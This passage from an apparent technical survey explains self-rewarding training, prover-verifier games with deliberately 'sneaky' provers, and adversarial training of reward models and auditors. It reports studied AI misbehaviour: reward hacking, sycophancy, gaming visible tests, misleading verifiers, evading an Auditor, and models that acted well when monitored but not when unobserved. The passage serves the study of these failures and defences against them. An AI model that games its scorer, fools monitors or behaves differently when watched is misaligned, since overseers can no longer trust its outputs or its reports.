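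2. It graded each answer three times, and Yuan and colleagues averaged the grades.
3. It trained with DPO on the best and the worst of the four, and the new model started the next round.

In this arrangement, the generator and judge share parameters, but training doesn't reward high grades. If the judge became uniformly more lenient, the same answers would still rank best and worst. If it gave everything a 5, no pairs would be left to train on, because Yuan and colleagues discarded ties. But the judge could rank answers wrongly, train on that ranking and become a worse judge in the next round.

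The opposite happened in their experiment. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, and how often that model's grades agreed with human rankings.

| Model | Win rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| After one self-rewarded round | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| After two | 20.44% | 81.7% |

The model got better at grading without any new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at grading.

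However, the average answer length also more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552, and AI judges often favour longer answers. A small blind comparison by Yuan and colleagues themselves supported the trend. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, so *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had the model judge solutions one step at a time. Yuan and colleagues ran only the two rounds shown in the table and expect the gains to level off in practice.

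There is a theoretical case for running more rounds of self-rewarded training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that a single update is likely to fail if the initial model is poor, but that the initial model's influence fades over repeated rounds. However, the reward in that theory is the model's own confidence in an answer, and the early rounds make the model more consistent without fitting it to any outside preference. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a judge that is consistently wrong.

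More recent experiments had mixed results on how long the gains last. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of the method on smaller models to train them to give safe answers, using GPT-5's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. Qwen-2.5-7B improved from 86.6% to 88.8%, 89.8% and 90.1%, so its gains per round shrank from 2.2 points to 0.3. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, and its agreement with GPT-5 when judging answers fell from 71.8% to 44.4%.

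Zhu and colleagues tested how accurate the judge has to be. They used Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, which agreed with GPT-5's verdicts 84.8% of the time, and reversed some of its correct verdicts before training.

| Agreement with GPT-5 at the start | Change in quality after three rounds, in points |
|---|---|
| 84.8% | +2.3 |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| About 76% | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

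The model stopped improving when its judge was still right about 80% of the time, but Zhu and colleagues found that this threshold differs between models and tasks.

A repeat of the experiment used a judge frozen at the start. Both versions shared the first update, which shows the immediate harm of bad labels. With 72.1% initial agreement, quality fell by a further 12.8 points over the next two rounds when the model judged itself, but by only 0.1 with the frozen judge. With 17.0% initial agreement, it fell by a further 48.8 points when the model judged itself and 6.0 with the frozen judge. Most of the later damage therefore came from the judge getting worse, not from its initial errors.

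Updating a scorer without an outside signal can make it worse than leaving it alone. In the earlier results, updating the scorer prevented reward hacking, but those scorers learned from outside information, such as a teacher's answers or a checker's verdicts. A self-rewarding judge changes only as a side effect of training on its own labels.

Zhu and colleagues propose a way to keep one network while limiting this side effect. Before each round, they calculate which directions in parameter space would change the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions and $g$ is the gradient for writing answers, they train with

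$$\hat g=g-\tfrac12\,QQ^\top g$$

which halves the part of the update that would alter those verdicts. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this lowered the final quality by only 0.2 points. For Llama-3.2-3B, it raised the final quality from 45.4% to 84.4%, which was still 4.2 points below the model's quality before any self-rewarded training.

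## Adding an adversary to improve the scorer

Self-rewarding judges can get worse because nothing in their training corrects them when they are wrong. Developers can instead train a second generator, an adversary, to expose a scorer's mistakes. They reward the adversary for misleading the scorer and train the scorer to judge the adversary's outputs accurately. They then use the improved scorer to train the generator they plan to deploy.

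Iterative RLHF corrects a reward model's errors only after the policy has learned to exploit them, by which point the policy may already be damaged. Developers can instead have an adversary exploit the errors, then discard the adversary once they have its outputs.

### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, study a verifier that must answer a yes-or-no question $x$ with the help of a message $z$ from a more powerful prover. The prover always argues for "yes". If $y$ is the correct answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $p_\phi$ is the probability that the verifier gives to an answer, then

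$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\phi(y\mid x,z)\right],\qquad J=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\phi(1\mid x,z)\right]$$

On questions whose answer is yes, $L=-J$, so the prover and verifier share an objective, but on all other questions the prover gains whenever the verifier moves towards the wrong answer.

Anil and colleagues want the game to produce a verifier that is both complete and sound. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is no. Whether an equilibrium has these properties depends on which player commits to a strategy first.

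When the prover moves first, the verifier learns what each message implies, so the prover does best by sending uninformative messages. Suppose half of all questions have the answer yes. Uninformative messages leave the verifier 50% sure of yes, and the prover's average loss is $\log2$, or 0.69. If half of its messages left the verifier 90% sure of yes and the other half left it 10% sure, the average loss would rise to 1.20. Anil and colleagues call the uninformative outcome "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true.

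Suppose the verifier moves first and commits to saying yes only when it can check the prover's message. A prover that sends uninformative messages then loses every question, including those it could have won with a valid proof, so the prover does better to send valid proofs where they exist. Anil and colleagues prove that reaching an equilibrium of this game is equivalent to finding a complete and sound protocol. The verifier must commit before it sees the question. Otherwise, it could ignore the prover and choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is correct for that question.

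When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, the honest protocol is an equilibrium, but there is another in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it, because neither gains by changing strategy alone.

Anil and colleagues tested the idea on small images that each contain one plus sign, either red or blue. The verifier has to identify the colour but can look at only part of the image, and the prover sends it a message indicating where to look. Accuracy during training could be misleading, because the verifier might be relying on a pattern in the prover's behaviour instead of checking the image. They therefore froze the verifier and gave the prover's side an advantage, either by training the prover further or by optimising the messages directly.

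The frozen verifier accepted every true claim and rejected at least 99% of the false ones. A verifier trained with a prover that shared its objective also accepted every true claim, but it rejected none of the false ones. Under the shared objective, the prover never had a reason to send a misleading message, so the verifier had no need to learn to check. The paper's tables label the rejection figures "precision", but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. The captions refer to specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which fits the numbers.

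### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the prover-verifier game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They had found that when a model was trained only to get grade-school mathematics problems right, people struggled to check its solutions, which became largely unintelligible late in training. They wanted solutions that a much smaller model could verify, hoping that people could verify them too.

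Their prover is one model from the GPT-4 family, which a prompt tells to be either helpful or "sneaky". The main verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Both models return to their original parameters at the start of every round, which has two parts:

1. The verifier trains to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, and the known answers to the problems supply the outside signal.
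2. The verifier stays fixed while the prover trains by reinforcement learning in both roles.

The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above or below the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The table shows the reward for a solution that scores 0.6 above average and for any solution that scores below average.

| Role and solution | 0.6 above average | Below average |
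|---|---|---|
| Helpful, correct | 0.6 | −1 |
| Helpful, wrong | −0.6 | −1 |
| Sneaky, wrong | 0.6 | −1 |
| Sneaky, correct | −0.6 | −1 |

The helpful prover can thus be penalized less for a convincing wrong solution than for an unconvincing correct one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that under this reward the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could judge solutions by style instead of by their mathematics. To investigate, they trained a very small classifier to tell the roles apart. With the reward in the table, the classifier was almost perfect at the end of the first round but did little better than guessing in the last. With the correctness-first reward, the roles stayed easy to separate.

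To test whether people could check the solutions, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each one and collected almost 16,000 judgments. Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

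The contractors seemed to find sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to judge, but that result is weak. It comes from a pilot study in which 10 people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their answers.

The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate adversaries against it with three different rewards and counted the steps until each found an exploit. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no adversary succeeded within 8,000 steps once the verifier had trained beyond the initial round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of adversary kept succeeding until the fourth round. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth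 of the prover's compute.

Some of this robustness doesn't require a sneaky role. In another version, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover only to raise the verifier's score, stopped when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, and added its solutions to the verifier's training data. This resembles iterative RLHF with a checker in place of labellers. In later rounds, the verifier withstood this kind of optimisation for longer, but its resistance to the other adversaries improved only sometimes. The pilot study found no significant change in how well people could check the solutions.

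### Separating the solution from the proof

Kim and Lee's method splits the helpful prover's work between two models. A solver trains only to get the answer right and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, and loses reward if it changes the answer. A sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer, and receives the correct one so that it can avoid it.

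The solver alone answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and the solver with its translator answered 56.9%. A prover trained on both tasks at once, as in Kirchner and colleagues' work, answered 22.3%. Kim and Lee caution that this prover may also have done worse because it could not reason privately before writing its proof. They observed that translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but they did not study whether people could check them.

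One weakness of the translator's reward is that, when the solver is wrong, the translator does better with a fairly convincing translation of the wrong answer than with an unconvincing one. A translation that keeps the wrong answer earns −2 if the verifier scores it below average. If it scores above average, it earns the negative of its normalised score, which is never lower than about −1.7 because there are only four translations per problem.

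### Adversaries for reward models

Most requests to a chatbot, unlike mathematics problems, have no known answer. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a second reward model, whose scores determine which of the adversary's answers count as bad. The method, Adv-RM, rewards the adversary most for answers that the target reward model scores above a normal answer and the second model scores very low. In the earlier example, the target model scores a flawed answer 10. If the second model gives that answer its true value of −5, the scores differ by 15 and the adversary has a strong incentive to write it. If the second model also scores it 10, the adversary has almost no incentive to do so.

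Bukharin and colleagues kept the answers on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and marked the ordinary one as preferred. They then added about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch, which a new adversary attacked. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

These labels depend on the assumption that disagreement means low quality. In a test with a gold reward model, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05) but had a strong negative correlation with it for the adversary's answers (−0.70). This is a reason to use disagreement to find extreme cases and not as a penalty throughout policy training. People also compared about 50 pairs of answers for each of three leading reward models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked. They found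 the adversary's answer worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs, so they would not have supported about a fifth of the automatic labels for the last model.

Policies trained with the new reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary ones. The best policy was only slightly better in the test with a gold reward model, so the main benefit was that training could run longer before it did harm. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark barely reflected the change. A simpler method that uses answers to unrelated prompts as the bad examples also did well, but training was less stable.

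*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second scorer, the Auditor, to an unchanged reward model. An adversary, the Hacker, trains to get high scores from the reward model without the Auditor detecting it. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred. It updates only when the Hacker is evading it, and keeps training on older exploits that it missed.

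The Auditor then stays fixed while a new policy trains on the reward

$$r_\phi(y)\,A(y)^\gamma$$

where $A(y)$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine and $\gamma$ sets how severely doubt reduces the reward. The formula works as intended only for positive scores. If an answer scores −2 and the Auditor is almost sure that it is an exploit, the reward rises to nearly 0. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so developers need to choose one with care.

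The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Test gaming means passing visible tests without solving the programming problem. The last column gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

| Policy training | Sycophancy | Test gaming | Passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
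| Original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Original reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The fourth row helps separate the effect of retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers from the effect of the Auditor. Retraining accounts for most of the reduction in both kinds of hacking, and the Auditor cuts sycophancy by a further 7 points and test gaming by 14. Beigi and colleagues suggest that Adv-RM lags because its two reward models learned the same biases from the same data, so they seldom disagree about a sycophantic answer. Even with the Auditor, the policy gamed the tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

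### What the adversary costs and what it misses

Adv-RM takes about 672 hours of GPU time, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Each round of attack and retraining takes as much GPU time as an ordinary RLHF run, because the adversary is a language model that must be trained with reinforcement learning.

The adversary's answers can also differ from those a normal policy would learn to write. Adv-RM found answers with blatant faults, such as missing punctuation or passages of nonsense. When Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for three times the optimal time, many of its answers were still good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting. Training on blatant faults still delayed reward hacking, so some of the protection carries over to ordinary policies. But the adversary's answers are not very diverse, and adding many more than 1,000 of them made the final policy worse.

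A scorer may learn to resist only the adversary it trained against. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested reward models and search-ranking models against several kinds of tampering, including small changes of wording and inserted sentences. Training against one kind often failed to protect against others. Combining several kinds gave stronger protection, and reward models trained this way reduced reward hacking in RLHF. Tamber and colleagues also found that a scorer can seem more robust than it is if the test gives the attacker too little time to search.

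The same caution applies to tests with adversaries that are instructed but not trained. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to difficult science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, and in 18 of 198 when Sonnet was told that the verifier was smaller and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. Those rates cover only two fixed strategies, so a prover trained against Haiku might succeed more often.

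### Whether the training teaches deception

A model that learns to mislead a scorer may become deceptive in other ways. Beigi and colleagues found some evidence of this when a Hacker trained only to game programming tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, although nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy. They also cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that had learned to exploit rewards later behaved well when monitored and pursued other goals when unobserved.

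This is a good reason to keep the adversary separate from the model that people will use. In both Adv-RM and Beigi and colleagues' method, the deployed policy starts from a model that never played the adversary, so only the scorer learns from the adversary's answers. Kirchner and colleagues' helpful and sneaky provers share parameters, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. However, they did not find that its solutions became harder to judge. Half of the helpful solutions shown to contractors were wrong, and the contractors' accuracy rose over the rounds.

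Kirchner and colleagues think the sneaky prover could supply subtly flawed solutions for training models that criticise others' work. But they warn that training a model's reasoning to look convincing could encourage the model to hide its intentions. They suggest leaving the reasoning alone and training another model to turn it into a readable proof, which is close to what Kim and Lee later did.

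The argument for accepting some of this risk is that a powerful generator might mislead its scorer anyway. Anil and colleagues assume from the start that the prover is untrustworthy. When they trained a verifier with only a cooperative prover, it accepted every false claim a prover later made.

Keeping the adversary separate doesn't remove the deployed policy's incentive to mislead. Beigi and colleagues' policy gets more reward when the Auditor rates an answer as genuine, so it benefits from any answer that fools both the Auditor and the reward model. They argue that an Auditor trained against deliberate evasion can withstand the weaker pressure of ordinary policy training. But both scorers are fixed during that training, and Gao and colleagues' policies eventually exploited fixed reward models even though they weren't rewarded for evasion.
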